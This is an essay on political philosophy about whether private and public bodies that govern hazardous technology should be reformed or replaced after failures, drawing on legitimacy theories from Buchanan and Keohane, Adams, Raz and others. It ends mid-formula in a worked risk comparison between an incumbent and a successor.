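# Reform or replacement of private authority over dangerous technology after failures

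## Private authority, failure, reform and replacement defined

Private authority over dangerous technology is the power of non-state organisations, such as firms, industry associations and standards bodies, to make decisions about hazardous activities that other people must follow in practice. For example, a chemical company decides how much toxic gas to keep beside a town, and a committee of engineers writes the test that a gas heater must pass. States also make many such decisions through regulatory agencies, but they leave a good share to private bodies, sometimes deliberately and sometimes because nobody in government took them up.

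When one of these bodies fails and people are harmed, someone has to choose between reform and replacement. Reform changes an institution's rules, people, powers or oversight but lets it keep its function. Replacement transfers the function to another institution, public or private, called the successor. The choice depends partly on safety and cost, and partly on whether the institution still has the right to make the decisions, which is a question from political philosophy. Most of the vocabulary comes from research on international trade, finance and the environment, and has to be adapted somewhat before it suits reactors and chemical plants.

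### Power, influence and authority

Power, in the widest sense, is the ability to affect what others do, so a burglar with a knife has power. Authority is narrower, and scholars of international relations usually distinguish it by recognition. *International Authority* (2017) defines political authority as the power to make collective decisions on the basis of "a recognized obligation to obey". Hall and Biersteker's *The emergence of private authority in the international system* similarly defines authority as one party claiming a right and the other acknowledging a duty. Bernstein's *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance* (2011) offers a practical test. A scheme has authority over firms if they accept its decisions in place of their own judgement, but no real authority if they decide each time whether to comply.

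Simple market influence fails that test. A car maker that switches to a different battery may move prices and ruin suppliers, but it has set no rule for anyone. The case is different when a large buyer writes rules for its suppliers. The political scientist Jessica Green, in an article for The Regulatory Review, gives the example of Walmart, which drew up sustainability standards for over two hundred products and required suppliers to meet them or lose its business. Green counts Walmart as a rule-maker even if a supplier thinks the standards are silly and complies only to keep the customer. Hall and Biersteker would look for some uncoerced acceptance, though they allow that acceptance can come from apathy, which makes their requirement much easier to meet.

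*Business authority in global governance* (Mende, 2022) describes a dispute over the word "authority". Some scholars define it as legitimate power, which makes the phrase "legitimate authority" redundant. Others hold that authority carries a claim to legitimacy that may be false. Only the second usage helps after a disaster. Under the first, a company would lose its authority by definition when it lost its right to decide, so nobody could ask whether a company that still runs the plant should go on running it. Private authority here therefore means the power of a non-state body to make decisions or rules that others in practice must follow, whether out of respect, habit or lack of an alternative. This definition includes Walmart's standards but excludes the car maker's choice of battery.

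These "others" vary. In *Private Authority and International Affairs*, an early collection on the subject from 1999, Cutler, Haufler and Porter examine firms that set rules both for themselves and for outsiders. In *Governance through Private Authority*, a review of that book, Buthe points out that its case studies divide along this line. In telecommunications standards, the companies that make the rules are mostly the ones that follow them, while bond-rating agencies judge outsiders. Dangerous technology also affects people who neither make the rules nor follow them, such as a family living beside a chemical works.

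### How a firm, a standards body and an agency come to decide

A firm's authority usually begins with ownership. Scott, in *Beyond Taxonomies of Private Authority in Transnational Regulation*, cites Robert Hale's 1923 argument that the state, by protecting property, gives power to whoever controls it. An AI developer controls its models, so it decides when a model is safe enough to release unless a law prevents it from doing so. Money and knowledge strengthen its position. Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, observe that AI research has become so expensive that only multinational corporations and well-funded start-ups make breakthroughs, and that these companies also inform the regulators. They add that nobody has authorised the companies to decide on other people's behalf.

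A standards body often gains authority through a gap in the law. The European Union's General Product Safety Directive, which a regulation superseded in 2024, required every product on the market to be safe. Where no more specific law applied, Scott explains, a manufacturer could show safety by following voluntary national standards that complied with private European ones. A committee that decides how hot a heater's casing may become therefore also decides, for most purposes, what the law means by a safe heater. A manufacturer can ignore the standard but then has to prove safety some other way. National governments could still restrict a product that met the standard if they judged it harmful.

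A state agency has public authority, which it gets from a statute. For example, a legislature might forbid anyone to run a nuclear reactor without a licence, set up an agency to grant licences, and leave the agency to work out what makes a reactor safe. The comparison includes public authority because a failed agency raises the same choice between reform and replacement, and an agency is often the obvious successor when a private body fails.

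### Authority that a state grants and authority that a body builds

Delegated authority is private authority that a state has granted and can take back. *Rethinking Private Authority* (Green, 2014) contrasts it with "entrepreneurial authority", which a private body builds by writing rules and persuading others to adopt them.

Green's two main examples come from climate policy. Under the Kyoto Protocol, states gave private verifiers the job of monitoring carbon-offset projects. Two non-governmental organisations created the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of rules for counting a company's emissions, without a mandate from states. Governments were still arguing at the time, and it became the usual standard for corporate emissions accounts. Green argues that states delegate when the powerful ones agree and a strong international organisation can oversee the private agents. When powerful states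 disagree and any such organisation is weak or absent, private bodies are more likely to make rules on their own. In a random sample of 152 environmental treaties from 1902 to 2002, she found that delegation was persistent but limited, and that states kept careful control.

Whether a state granted a private body its authority matters most right after the body fails, because a state can revoke authority it granted. Otherwise, it has to pass a new law, sponsor a rival body or pressure the existing one until it changes.

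Many cases fall between the two. Hall and Biersteker ask whether a state has delegated its authority, enabled others to take it up, or merely lost it through inaction, and often the answer is some of each. Scott's account of British advertising, a low-risk field, describes one such mixed case. The industry apparently set up the Advertising Standards Authority to protect its own reputation. Governments then steered the body for years by threatening legislation, without formally granting it any authority. Later the statutory regulator, Ofcom, delegated broadcast advertising to it as well but kept backup enforcement powers. The organisation therefore has self-made authority over print and delegated authority over broadcasting.

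### Legitimacy, belief, law and justice

Legitimacy, the right to exercise authority, is a moral status. It differs from perceived legitimacy, the widespread belief that an institution has that right. Buchanan and Keohane (2006) start from this distinction in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, which covers bodies such as the World Trade Organization. They remark that people who argue over whether that organisation is legitimate disagree about whether it has the right to rule, not about what anyone believes.

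Much of the research on private authority uses "legitimacy" to mean the belief that an institution has a right to rule. Bernstein combines the belief with the right, defining political legitimacy as the acceptance and justification of shared rule by a community, because he wants to explain how certain reasons come to count as justifications. Anyone deciding what to do with a failed institution has to separate the two, since an institution can have either without the other. The public may fully trust a company that hides its leaks, or stop trusting an honest inspectorate because of a rumour. Perceived legitimacy matters in practice because it affects whether people will cooperate with an institution, but it does not determine whether they should.

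On Buchanan and Keohane's account, the right has two parts. The people who run the institution are morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and the people subject to the rules have "content-independent" reasons to comply, or at least to let others comply. Such reasons hold whatever people think of a particular rule. Suppose an inspector orders a plant to shut down a line because of a valve that the plant's engineers consider sound. If the inspectorate is legitimate, the engineers have a reason to shut down the line even though they disagree with the order. This notion is weaker than what philosophers commonly ask of a state, which is a full duty to obey together with a right to coerce. It fits private bodies better because few of them claim either.

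Authority can be legal without being legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane describe a "Pedigree View", on which an international institution is legitimate if states created it by the proper legal procedures. They reject this view, in part because many of the consenting states are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens. It is hard to see how the consent of such governments could confer a right to rule. Similarly, even if a company owns its plant lawfully and has every permit it needs, whether it should decide how much risk the neighbours bear remains an open question.

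Justice is a stricter standard than legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane give two reasons for not requiring an institution to be just before granting it the right to rule. First, people disagree too much about justice to agree on which institutions to support under that requirement. Second, even if they agreed, refusing support to every unjust institution would hinder progress towards justice, which needs institutions that work. An agency that charges small firms an unfair licence fee acts unjustly but does not thereby lose its right to inspect them.

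*Doing Good Together*, an article on competition law, argues that the demands of political legitimacy apply to firms that cooperate with one another, and that regulatory agencies and parliaments should be able to control their agreements. A sceptic may object that these demands do not apply to a company, which is a private party looking after its own property. Mende gives the example of a parent who regulates how his or her own children play, which is not political, whereas a demand to regulate the play of every child in the neighbourhood for the sake of public quiet may well be a claim to govern. Keeping a tank of poison gas beside a town is like the second case. The sceptic's objection still has some force where permits and the law of damages already protect the neighbours well, because the company then decides less and has less to justify.

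### Four kinds of failure

"Failure" covers very different things. Imagine a plant that stores chlorine, and a leak that injures people in the next street.

The harm may have occurred despite sound practice, for example if the operators followed the best available knowledge but an earthquake stronger than any on record cracked the tank. Good practice reduces risk but does not eliminate it, so some harm of this kind will occur given enough plants and years.

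Or the cause may have been incompetence. The staff may have meant well, but nobody on site could work out how fast the pressure would rise on a hot day. The failure was due to incompetence rather than bad luck if a competent operator, knowing what could be known at the time, would have acted differently.

A breach of the institution's own rules is a separate matter. For example, the plant's manual forbids filling the tank beyond four-fifths, but the managers filled it completely before a holiday. A breach requires a real commitment, and European consumer law has a usable test for one. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, as Scott reports, a trader faces penalties for breaking a code of conduct it has claimed to follow, provided the commitment is firm and verifiable. A promise to "strive for excellence" is neither, so it cannot be breached.

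Concealment is the failure to tell the truth to those entitled to it. For example, the managers might write a false level in the log or tell the inspector that the tank had never leaked. Concealment can happen without any injury, and it can hide each of the other kinds of failure.

One event may involve several of these kinds of failure. The overfilled tank, for example, could involve ignorance of the danger, a broken rule and a false log. The failures also take different forms in bodies that do not handle chlorine. A standards committee breaches its own rules when it skips a required consultation, and a certifier is incompetent when its auditors cannot read the drawings they approve.

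### The possible responses, in order of severity

The responses to a failure can be ranked by how much control the institution loses.

1. Internal repair. The institution investigates itself and changes its practice, and no outsider orders anything.
2. Imposed changes of leadership or procedure. An owner, a court or a government makes the institution dismiss its managers or adopt new rules. A threat may be enough, as with the advertising body.
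3. Outside oversight. Another body gains the right to inspect, to demand records and to publish what it finds, while the institution goes on making the decisions. The overseer can itself be private. The ISEAL Alliance, in Scott's account, writes codes of good practice for member organisations that are themselves private regulators. An association of the bodies it oversees is, admittedly, a rather mild outsider.
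4. Withdrawal of some powers. The plant may no longer approve its own tank designs, say, but it runs everything else as before.
5. Transfer of the function to a successor. Someone else now runs the plant, writes the standard or issues the licence.
6. An end to the activity. Nobody stores chlorine there any more.

The ranking measures how much the institution loses, and the harm to everyone else may follow a different order. For example, closing a waterworks' chlorine store hurts the people who drink the water, and a mild response to a dangerous operator may lead to deaths. A government also doesn't have to start at the top of the list and work down. If it finds a falsified log, it may well impose a new manager and an outside inspector on the same day.

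### Where reform shades into replacement

Internal repair, imposed changes and outside oversight are all reform, because the institution keeps its function. Transferring that function to someone else is replacement. Ending the activity is neither, because no one receives the function. Withdrawing some of an institution's powers can be either reform or replacement, and names and legal forms are a poor guide to which it is.

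If a government abolishes an agency after a scandal and re-creates it a month later under a new name, with the same staff, manuals and minister, it has legally replaced the agency but changed very little in practice. This may not even count as reform, since the people who made the bad decisions can make them again in the same way. But shared staff alone do not show that a replacement is only nominal. Few people know how to inspect a reactor, so any successor would have to hire many of its inspectors from the old agency. A successor with a different mandate, different leadership and no duty to promote the industry it inspects may be a new institution even if it employs the same inspectors.

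In the opposite case, an owner keeps a firm but loses control of its safety decisions. Suppose an outside safety director, whom the owner can neither dismiss nor overrule, now decides whether the plant may run. The owner has been replaced in deciding what is safe, just as if the state had bought the plant. A newspaper would still call this a reform, because the company keeps its name and the owner keeps the shares and profits. If the owner could overrule the director, the same appointment would be oversight, or only advice.

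Whether a measure counts as reform or replacement depends on which function is in question, and a single measure can reform a company while replacing its authority over safety. Classifying each case requires establishing who can now make the kind of decision that went wrong, and who can overrule them.

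## Why a judgment of legitimacy bears on the choice

A government dealing with a failed institution can estimate how much harm each option would do, add the cost of changing over, and look for the lowest total, but Buchanan and Keohane think people also need to judge whether the institution is legitimate. On their account, calling an institution legitimate but flawed signals that critics should try to reform it rather than reject it outright. They derive this from what people use judgments of legitimacy for.

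### The argument from what the judgments are for

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. People need institutions to get certain goods, such as common rules and reliable information, that they cannot get by acting separately.
2. An institution can supply these goods only if most of the people it addresses treat its rules as binding and everyone else lets it work.
3. People have different interests and moral views, so they disagree about which institution would be best.
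4. If everyone supported only the institution they thought best, or only a fully just one, no institution would have enough support to work.
5. Self-interest and fear are unreliable substitutes for moral support, because interests change and threats lose their credibility.
6. People therefore need a shared moral standard that demands more than "better than nothing" and less than justice.
7. An institution that meets this standard deserves support, or at least freedom from interference, and its critics should aim at reform.

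The argument depends on the disagreement it describes. Few people, by contrast, care which side of the road they drive on. Once a country has settled on the left and fines anyone who doesn't comply, self-interest keeps nearly everyone on the left, so nobody has to ask whether the rule is legitimate.

The argument fits some private bodies better than others. It suits a standards committee well, because makers, fitters and inspectors of gas heaters all gain from having a single test, even though each would prefer a slightly different one, and the test is of little use if half of them ignore it. It suits a chemical company less well. The company needs its neighbours not to blockade the gates, and to believe the siren if there is a leak, but its customers get their chlorine whether or not anyone thinks it has a right to store it. Here the argument supports a duty not to interfere with the company,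 and probably not much more.

Someone living beside the plant could also accept every premise and resist the conclusion. She may agree that people generally do better with a shared standard but still ask why that gives this company a right to put her at risk. Buchanan and Keohane reply that usefulness is only part of the case. An institution that meets all their criteria also avoids the gravest moral wrongs and stays open to correction by outsiders, and they think these features together amount to a right to rule. The strength of this reply depends on how sound the criteria are.

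### Criteria that add up

Buchanan and Keohane call their full set of criteria for legitimacy the "Complex Standard". It starts with the continuing consent of democratic states, which they presume to be necessary but do not think sufficient. It adds three substantive criteria. Minimal moral acceptability means that the institution does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, which include physical security. Comparative benefit means that no feasible alternative would do significantly more good, after counting the burdens of changing over. Institutional integrity means that the institution does what it professes to do. The institution must also give outsiders the information they need to judge it, and let them challenge its goals and the terms on which it is held accountable.

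A private company has no member states to consent to its authority, so the nearest equivalent is permission from a democratic legislature. That permission may be a detailed licence or merely the absence of a prohibition. The human rights criterion is easier to apply to a company, and it may be the most important one for dangerous technology, because a plant that keeps injuring its neighbours through neglect threatens their physical security.

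Buchanan and Keohane also warn against "duty dumping", assuming that an institution has a duty simply because it has the means and nobody else is acting. This mistake is easy to make after an accident. Suppose a faulty heater kills a family, and the public blames the committee that wrote the test because nobody checked whether the heater had passed it. Even if the committee had the engineers to check, its failure to do so counts against its legitimacy only if checking was its job.

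They treat the three substantive criteria as what the philosopher John Rawls called "counting principles" rather than as strict conditions: the more of the criteria an institution meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. They reason that in extraordinary circumstances an institution might fail one or two and still reasonably count as legitimate. This could happen if there were no feasible alternative, if having no institution at all would be grim enough, and if there were reason to believe that the institution had the resources and political will to correct itself. For example, a body without integrity might still be legitimate if it gave important protection to basic human rights and the alternatives were even less acceptable. But a gradual increase in trade would not excuse a body that abused human rights.

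This flexibility seems right, because strict conditions would give absurd results in such cases. But an institution can meet the criteria to a greater or lesser degree, while a government must at some point decide whether it keeps its function. Buchanan and Keohane give neither weights for the criteria nor a score below which an institution loses the right to rule, so two careful people could apply their standard to the same company and disagree.

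### An illegitimate institution kept, a legitimate one replaced

If critics should reform a legitimate institution, it is tempting to add that they should replace an illegitimate one. Neither rule holds without exceptions.

Suppose a company has failed badly on integrity by falsifying its reactor's temperature records for years. Locking out its operators tomorrow would still be reckless, because only they know how to keep this reactor's fuel cool, and training a new crew will take a year. Buchanan and Keohane's exception for extraordinary circumstances comes close to this case, but it allows that such an institution may count as legitimate after all, and only if there is reason to expect it to correct itself. That is doubtful after years of false records.

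The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* reports a view on which political authority can be morally justified without being legitimate. Applied to the reactor, this means that the government is justified in leaving the company in place for the year although the company has no right to be there. A legitimate operator could expect others to respect its decisions, but a mere caretaker can expect only that people let the cooling continue, and the government may dictate the rest. Treating the company as a caretaker seems better here, because it doesn't imply that being indispensable gives the company a right to operate the reactor.

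Judging an institution illegitimate isn't a strong reason to replace it rather than reform it. Buchanan and Keohane write that when people widely come to believe an institution falls short, coordination may break down until the institution changes or a better one replaces it.

The other rule fails too. A legislature might replace two sound agencies, one for reactors and one for chemical plants, with a single new body to save money. If it follows the proper procedure, gives notice and keeps inspections going throughout, the merger may still be a mistake, but it is hard to say whose rights it violates. Legitimacy gave the reactor agency a right to inspect without obstruction and gave plant managers reasons to follow its orders, but it did not give the agency a right against the legislature to exist for ever. Buchanan and Keohane say only that their advice about legitimate institutions holds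 generally, and a lawful decision by the body that created the institution looks like a clear exception.

A government therefore cannot choose between reform and replacement solely by judging whether an institution is legitimate. That judgment does affect what others may do to the institution, and a narrower definition of legitimacy makes this easier to see.

### Adams's right to function

The philosopher N. P. Adams, in *Institutional Legitimacy*, reduces legitimacy to whether others must allow an institution to carry on or may coercively interfere with it. Adams holds that an institution consists mainly of people who accept certain roles and the norms that go with them. Accepting a role is normally an exercise of a person's freedom, so every institution starts with a case in its favour. A legitimate institution has a right to function, and others have a matching duty not to stop it by coercion.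 They need not obey it or help it, and they may protest against it freely.

An institution can forfeit its right against interference by violating other people's rights, or by culpably risking such violations. A single wrong is usually not enough. Individuals keep a right against interference in some of the wrong things they do, and Adams extends this to institutions, partly because they need room to make mistakes and reform. If every mistake made it permissible to coerce an institution, nobody could pursue a difficult aim. Adams gives four examples. The mob and the Ku Klux Klan are illegitimate because they use murderous violence. A maker of ultraviolent films and a golf club with racist membership rules deserve condemnation, but in his view others may not forcibly close them.

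Adams also distinguishes between kinds of interference, so an institution may lose its protection against punishment but keep its right to function. This matches the lower steps on the scale of responses, where a company that breaks a safety rule can become liable to a heavy fine without losing its plant.

Adams's definition suits private authority because it doesn't depend on whether an institution rules anyone. He imagines a body that only gives advice, which nearly everyone follows. It recommends that women not work outside the home, and the few women who ignore the advice find that employers discount them and schools have no place for them. The body commands and forces no one, but Adams argues that its legitimacy is in question because of what its advice does to people's rights. Similarly, a voluntary engineering standard can leave a town living with a risk that a committee thought acceptable,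 though the committee never issued an order.

### Purpose and the strictness of the standard

How much wrongdoing an institution can commit before it loses its legitimacy depends on what it is for. In *Legitimacy and Institutional Purpose*, Adams starts from the fact that every institution concentrates power, which is risky, and people have rights against unreasonable risk. Whether a risk is unreasonable depends partly on the reason for taking it. An ambulance driver may race through town to get a badly injured person to hospital, but not for fun, even if the danger to bystanders is the same.

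A morally mandatory purpose, one that people are obliged to pursue, lowers the standard an institution must meet to be legitimate. Criminal courts will sometimes punish innocent people, which is a serious wrong, but they can still be legitimate because somebody has to do justice. A mandatory purpose also makes the alternatives relevant. Adams imagines moving the best American hospital of the mid-nineteenth century to the present with its staff and equipment unchanged. The hospital could have been legitimate in its own time, when nobody knew how to treat cancer, but it would be illegitimate today because people can fairly easily set up a much better one.

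People may give up a merely permissible purpose without doing anything wrong, so there is little reason to tolerate an institution that violates rights in pursuing it, even if no other institution could do the job. But Adams holds that only sufficiently serious violations of rights, not inefficiency, can make an institution with a permissible purpose illegitimate. He disagrees here with Buchanan and Keohane, who count a much better alternative against the legitimacy of any institution of the kind they discuss.

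A waterworks that disinfects a city's drinking water and a mill that bleaches paper might keep identical chlorine tanks. Providing safe water is plausibly mandatory, while whitening paper is only permissible. Even if both tanks expose the neighbours to the same risk, the waterworks may be legitimate and the mill illegitimate. The mill's owners can't defend it by showing that nobody else could bleach paper more safely, because people could do without the bleaching. Ending the bleaching is therefore a realistic option, whereas closing the waterworks would require a successor or another way to disinfect the water.

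The mill's owners also get some protection. A competitor's ability to run the mill at half the cost gives nobody a right to take it over. Adams ties forfeiture to culpable wrongdoing, so the owners would not forfeit their right over an injury caused by an unforeseeable earthquake either. But a culpable risk can forfeit the right before anyone gets hurt, so a near miss caused by a valve that the managers knew was faulty could be enough.

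Adams's account leaves two difficulties for dangerous technology. First, he does not say how much risk is unreasonable for a permissible purpose, which is what most of the practical dispute over a plant is about. Second, even the mill has a mandatory task. Nobody has to bleach paper, but somebody has to keep the chlorine from escaping while it is in the tank. A government that closes the mill still needs a competent crew to watch and empty the tank. So even if alternatives may be irrelevant to whether the mill should keep producing, they matter a great deal to who should handle the chlorine.

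An institution's purposes can also be hard to identify. Adams points out that what an institution declares may differ from what it does, citing the Klan's constitution, which professes love and peace, and that institutions often have several purposes. Since a mandatory purpose gives an institution more leeway, a company has a motive to claim one. A firm that sells a tenth of its chlorine to waterworks and the rest to paper mills may well present itself as a guardian of public health. A regulator should ask what the dangerous part of the business is for, and whether the essential part could continue with a smaller chlorine tank.

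### Agreeing on the criteria first

Buchanan and Keohane offered a list of criteria for legitimacy, and Adams offers principles for setting such criteria. Buchanan took a different approach in *The Heart of Human Rights* (2013). *Legitimacy, Metacoordination and Context-Dependence* (Maffettone and Ulas 2019) explains and largely accepts that approach. Institutions coordinate what people do, for example by getting all heater makers to use one test. But people also have to coordinate their attitudes to institutions by converging on public standards that an institution must meet to earn the respect it needs. Buchanan calls this "metacoordination". On this view, the philosopher's job is to help people assess legitimacy in a morally defensible way rather than give them the criteria.

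On Maffettone and Ulas's reading, no determinate standard of legitimacy applies to an institution until people have converged on one. Suppose a disaster occurs at a plant, and nobody had agreed beforehand what its safety board must do to keep its position. On this reading, there is not yet a settled answer to whether the board has lost that position. The argument will shift from the failure to the standard, and the board's supporters and opponents will each propose whichever standard suits them. This is a practical reason to agree on criteria before they are needed.

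Maffettone and Ulas complain that Buchanan does not specify who takes part in the process of agreeing or what rules govern their discussion. They argue that the answers should depend on circumstances. Their proposal directly varies only the process, but the criteria may vary as a result, so people could hold two institutions with the same function to different standards. They discuss three relevant circumstances.

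The first is urgency. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, the World Health Organization publicly criticised states that ignored its guidance and warned travellers away from affected places in China, Hong Kong and Canada, though it had no mandate to issue such warnings. States went along with this and in 2005 wrote the emergency powers into international health rules. Maffettone and Ulas think the states' acquiescence was enough to legitimise the extension of power, because everyone recognised the danger and wanted it contained. Had the organisation done the same over poor food hygiene, the states' silence would have been much weaker evidence of legitimacy, and they would have needed a proper debate.

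It also matters whether the institution already exists. Maffettone and Ulas argue that the European monetary union should have had wide public approval and a shared purpose before it began, and that it had neither. Demanding both now, and declaring the union illegitimate without them, could help cause a collapse in which savers empty their bank accounts. Dismantling an institution people depend on has different consequences from refusing to create one, so in their view the union may now need only sufficient acquiescence.

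The remaining factor is how much attention people pay to the institution. Hardly anyone thinks about the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, so governments, industry experts, campaigners and others who already follow its work will by default set the criteria for judging its legitimacy on everyone else's behalf.

Two limits apply in all circumstances. The institution must not systematically violate basic human rights, and people's acceptance does not count if the institution deliberately produced it, for instance by inventing an emergency.

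Applied to dangerous technology, the proposal has a serious weakness, which Maffettone and Ulas partly acknowledge. If institutions face an easier test once removing them would be harmful, their founders have an incentive to build first and seek approval later. Maffettone and Ulas reply that insurance also encourages risk-taking and is still worth having. But insurers limit that risk-taking by charging more for bad risks and refusing some claims, and a company that has made itself indispensable faces no similar limits unless a government imposes them. The proposal's limit on invented emergencies only partly helps, because it doesn't cover real emergencies that an institution causes through negligence. Suppose a tank leaks and the company takes command of the evacuation because only its staff know what was inside. People may have to follow the company's directions that night, but their compliance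 should not count as approval of its staying in charge.

A technical standards committee also differs from the bank in who is motivated to set its criteria. These are usually manufacturers, and the people who bear the risk may not hear of the committee until an accident happens. An accident makes many more people care about the criteria, which is a good reason to reopen those that the industry settled among its own members.

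Buchanan, much like Adams, holds that the criteria for legitimacy should vary with an institution's nature and function. Maffettone and Ulas object that if people have to agree on the criteria themselves, a theorist cannot decide this for them in advance. But Maffettone and Ulas do not leave everything to agreement, since they set two limits of their own. One could reasonably add a third limit, on how much danger an institution may create for an optional purpose, because it would also protect people whom the majority might outvote.

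### Who may carry out a replacement, and who must make the case

If an institution is legitimate, only someone with authority over it may take its function away by law or command. That is normally the legislature for a public agency, the state for a body with delegated authority, and the membership for an industry association. Buchanan and Keohane mention the United Nations Commission on Human Rights, which had lost credibility by admitting notorious human rights abusers and was chaired by Libya in 2003. In 2005 Secretary-General Kofi Annan called for replacing it with a smaller council whose members would be elected by two-thirds of the General Assembly. Although the commission's legitimacy was weak, the proposal to replace it still went through the UN, its parent organisation.

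It is harder to say who may act against an illegitimate institution. On Adams's definition, nobody has a duty to leave such an institution alone. That does not entitle a rival firm or an angry crowd to seize the plant, because permission to stop someone does not include permission to take over their job. Whoever takes over will make decisions that bind others, and needs their own right to do so. And if anyone could install a successor, people would return to the disagreement that a shared standard is meant to overcome. Adams observes that within a state the law usually settles which institutions others must leave alone, so a public authority acting under law should normally carry out the replacement. If the law still protects an institution that has forfeited its right, as it once protected the Klan, the usual remedy is to change the law. Across borders there may be no such authority, and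 the question of who may act remains open.

An institution's legitimacy also limits how others may reform or replace it. A state may let a legitimate body's licence expire, or repeal its mandate after fair notice. Customers may move to a competitor, and Adams notes that a firm can drive a rival out of business through fair competition without violating its right to function. He adds that legislators may have good reason to forbid a whole type of business because of its overall effects, even if no firm has done anything wrong. But they may not send the police to seize one blameless firm because they would prefer another owner. Some kinds of coercion are permissible against an illegitimate institution, but not all. For example, if dismissing the managers would end the danger, confiscating the company needs further justification.

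Legitimacy also affects who bears the burden of proof. Anyone who wants to replace a legitimate institution should have to show that a successor would do enough good to justify the disruption. Even a legislature with the authority to abolish a sound agency owes the public a reason. If the institution is illegitimate, its defenders have to make the case. Buchanan and Keohane's exception suggests they must show that there is no feasible alternative, that doing without the institution would be grim, and that it is able and willing to correct itself. The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence, as is usual in the weeks after an accident. If nobody can tell whether a successor would be safer, a legitimate operator stays while the inquiry continues, but an illegitimate one has to go unless its defenders can show that removing it would be more dangerous than leaving it in place.

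## Judging an institution by its results

On a performance-based account, an institution's legitimacy depends on how well it does its job. This is a natural way to judge an institution after a disaster, but it requires a baseline. The baseline could be having no institution, what people would do on their own judgement, or another institution that might take over. How much an accident counts against the institution may depend greatly on which baseline is used.

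### Solving problems that people cannot solve alone

In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) uses Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people to distinguish two sides of legitimacy. The input side ("by the people") requires that binding decisions come from what citizens want, and the output side ("for the people") requires that they serve citizens' common interest. The output argument is that a body with binding powers can deal with some problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot. On this argument, people gain control over their common fate by obeying such a body, even when they dislike a particular decision.

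Scharpf's output legitimacy requires government both to solve problems effectively and to have safeguards against abuse. The safeguards include individual rights, independent courts and officials who answer to voters. They protect minorities and keep office holders from serving themselves and their clients, but they can also make it harder for government to act. For example, an agency that needs three other bodies to agree before it can close a leaking plant is unlikely to abuse its powers, but it will probably take longer to stop the leak.

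Scharpf was writing about democratic states, where he expects input and output arguments to complement each other. He thinks self-governing associations have little power of their own, because they rely on voluntary compliance or operate "in the shadow of the state", whose laws they need for enforcement. That describes a standards committee fairly well. It fits a chemical company less well because, although the company also depends on the state's laws, its neighbours never joined it.

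On this account, the right response to a failure depends on its cause. Scharpf distinguishes two explanations for citizens' discontent with their governments: officials may have become less willing to act in citizens' interests, or less able to. The same distinction applies to a failed plant. If the managers skipped maintenance to pay a dividend, a successor with different incentives may well do better. But if no valve on the market could have held the pressure, a successor would face the same problem, and using a smaller tank would help more than replacing the operator.

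It also matters whose problems the institution is supposed to solve. Scharpf points out that a German interest-rate decision could put people out of work in France, where nobody had authorised it. Similarly, a company may serve its customers well while endangering the people downwind. Results are good or bad only relative to a particular group, so someone has to decide which group counts before judging them.

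### Doing better by following directives

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise his answer, the "service conception", as the view that the main function of government is to help people act on reasons that already bind them. Under his test, the "normal justification thesis", the normal way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to you by accepting that person's directives than by relying on your own judgement.

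A fitter installing a gas heater already has an excellent reason not to poison the family, but working out the right flue width is difficult. If he gets it right 90 times in 100 on his own and 99 times by following a standards committee's table, the table has authority over him on flue widths. Raz adds that the committee should base its directives on reasons that apply to the fitter, such as the family's safety, and that these should replace his own calculation. If he followed the table only when it agreed with his own answer, he would be back to 90 in 100.

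The thesis is limited by the independence condition, which says that authority is justified only where getting the answer right matters more than deciding for oneself. Flue widths easily meet this condition, but a person's choice of religion doesn't.

One wrong entry in the table would not end the committee's authority, because the fitter could expect about one error in 100 from the start. A failure matters if it changes how reliable he can expect the table to be. If an inquiry found that the committee had copied its figures from a manufacturer's brochure, the fitter might do just as well with his own calculations. Authority can also differ from person to person, so after a failure the committee might lose its authority over an experienced heating engineer but keep it over an apprentice.

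The thesis has two gaps when the choice is between reform and replacement. First, it compares an institution's judgement with a person's own, not with another institution's. Almost any chlorine company knows better than its neighbours what they should do when the siren sounds, so even a badly run company could pass. Second, the thesis concerns directives, but the company exercises much of its power in other ways. "Stay indoors" is a directive to the neighbours, while installing a larger tank exposes them to more risk without directing them to do anything.

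### Doing better than a feasible alternative

Under Buchanan and Keohane's comparative-benefit condition, an institution's legitimacy is in question if a feasible alternative would provide significantly greater benefits, can be reached without excessive transition costs, and meets their minimal standard on human rights. Transition costs are the harm, expense and added risk of replacing one institution with another, including the price of retraining a crew and the accidents the crew causes while it learns.

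Each part of the condition excludes a bad argument for replacement. A slightly better operator isn't enough, because Buchanan and Keohane distinguish legitimacy from optimal efficiency and regard stability as a virtue. An ideal agency isn't enough either if the inspectors it needs don't exist. An operator who would run the plant safely but with forced labour fails the human rights test.

A harmful failure can be evidence that an institution does less good than previously thought, or that an alternative would do more. Failing to improve afterward can also count against it. Buchanan and Keohane argue that if an institution is persistently much less effective than it could be, its leaders are probably either grossly incompetent or not serious about its purpose. A company that leaves a faulty valve in place for a year after an accident therefore has a weaker claim to its authority than one that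 replaces the valve within a week, even if no second accident follows.

The comparison has to be between two options a government could actually get: the incumbent as it would be after reform, and a real successor, including its difficult first years. Critics often compare the incumbent at its worst with an imagined successor that never makes mistakes. The incumbent's defenders do something similar when they assume every promised reform will work and dwell on the successor's inexperience. Buchanan and Keohane do not state this comparison, but it follows from their feasibility requirement, because a reformed incumbent is itself a feasible alternative to the unreformed one.

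The comparison should also include a forecast. Buchanan and Keohane say that comparative benefit measures only the current situation, while institutional integrity gives some assurance about the future. If managers have falsified the plant's logs, their promise to halve the accident rate is less credible than the same promise from managers who reported their mistakes.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a reformed incumbent has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year. A successor with a new crew has a 4% chance in each of its first three years and a 0.5% chance each year after that.

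Over the first three years, the expected number of accidents is 0.03 under the incumbent and 0.12 under the successor. The difference of 0.09 then shrinks by 0.005 a year, so it takes another 18 years to disappear. After 21 years, the expected total is 0.21 accidents under either institution.

In general, let *a* be the incumbent's yearly risk, *c* the successor's yearly risk during a changeover of *T* years, and *b* its yearly risk afterwards. If *c* is greater than *a* and *a* is greater than *b*, the expected totals are equal after *N* years, where

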